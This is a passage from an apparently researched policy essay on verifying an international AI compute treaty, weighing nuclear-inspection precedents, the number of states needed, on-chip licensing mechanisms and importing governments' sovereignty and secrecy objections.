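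Nuclear inspectors have also long had trouble finding undeclared sites. In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A compute treaty limited to declared data centers would have the same weakness, and China's missing supercomputers show that a state may leave its best machines off a list.

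### Do more programs make agreement harder?

The verification survey argues that concentrating AI compute, for example through export controls, makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to take part. This suggests that many sovereign compute programs would make monitoring harder. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet negotiated the kind of agreement it concerns, and the effect depends on how that agreement is organized.

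If every pair of countries had to negotiate its own inspections, the United States, China and the ten largest sovereign spenders would need 66 agreements. Replacing those ten with all 67 countries in the CNAS index would raise the number to 2,346. A common agency like the IAEA needs only one agreement with each state. The IAEA also has simplified rules for roughly a hundred states with little or no nuclear material. A compute agency could similarly ask states with a few hundred chips for a yearly declaration and send its inspectors to the few with large clusters.

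More participants also mean more chances for someone to refuse. Suppose each state had a 95% chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would join is 54% with twelve states but 13% with forty. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration. The chance of every state joining matters most if a single state outside the agreement could defeat its purpose.

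The number of states needed for an agreement on training runs depends on its compute threshold. An agreement covering only frontier runs needs about a dozen states, because spending is so concentrated that few others could soon carry out such a run. An agreement covering all runs above 10^25 FLOP needs many more, because many more governments can afford the chips. At that threshold, each new sovereign program may add a state whose consent matters.

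The history of nuclear weapons suggests that which states refuse to join an agreement matters more than how many must agree. Nearly all countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out one of the two countries most able to train frontier models.

State-run computers are the hardest for domestic regulators to control, but they could be among the easiest to put under a treaty if their governments were willing. Unlike a company, a state can sign a treaty. It can also open its own cluster to inspectors by a government decision, whereas it may need new legislation to send them into a private data center. A foreign-run sovereign cloud is more complicated still, because the operator's home government may also have a say.

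But states can also withdraw from a treaty, whereas a company cannot exempt itself from the law of the country where it operates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Objections from governments that import chips

The 2026 review lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. Importing governments would depend on mechanisms inside chips that are mostly American. A government that builds its own cluster to avoid being cut off would have little reason to accept a chip that needs a license to keep running.

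One reply is to share control of the mechanism. The review describes a separate security processor that supervises the AI chip, and notes that its inventors recommend open-source designs for the processor. Any government could then examine the design, and an international body could issue the licenses. But a country without a chip factory would have to trust that the manufacturer had followed the design.

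Governments also fear that inspections will expose secrets. Inspectors can count chips or limit network connections without reading any code, which protects most military and commercial information. For closed sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent called managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. Managed access works better for counting chips than for confirming what a secret program does.

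A declaration can also harm the state that makes it, even if it reveals no secrets. In the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist said that institutions had stopped sending data to TOP500 because of worsening relations with the United States. In April 2021, a month after the tests, the United States had restricted exports to the laboratories and suppliers behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Tom's Hardware suggests that China could risk disclosing LineShine because it contains no Western parts that Washington could withhold. A treaty could forbid members to use declarations when deciding on export controls, but a government that depends on American chips might not trust that promise.

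The third complaint is about unequal duties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, while the other members must accept them on all their nuclear material. If the United States and China obtained a similar exception from a compute treaty, inspections would take place in the countries with the fewest chips. Applying one compute threshold to every state would answer the complaint, and most inspections would then take place in the United States and China. Neither country seems close to accepting this, since China has not listed its OceanLight or Tianhe-3 supercomputers in more than five years, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful US government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.
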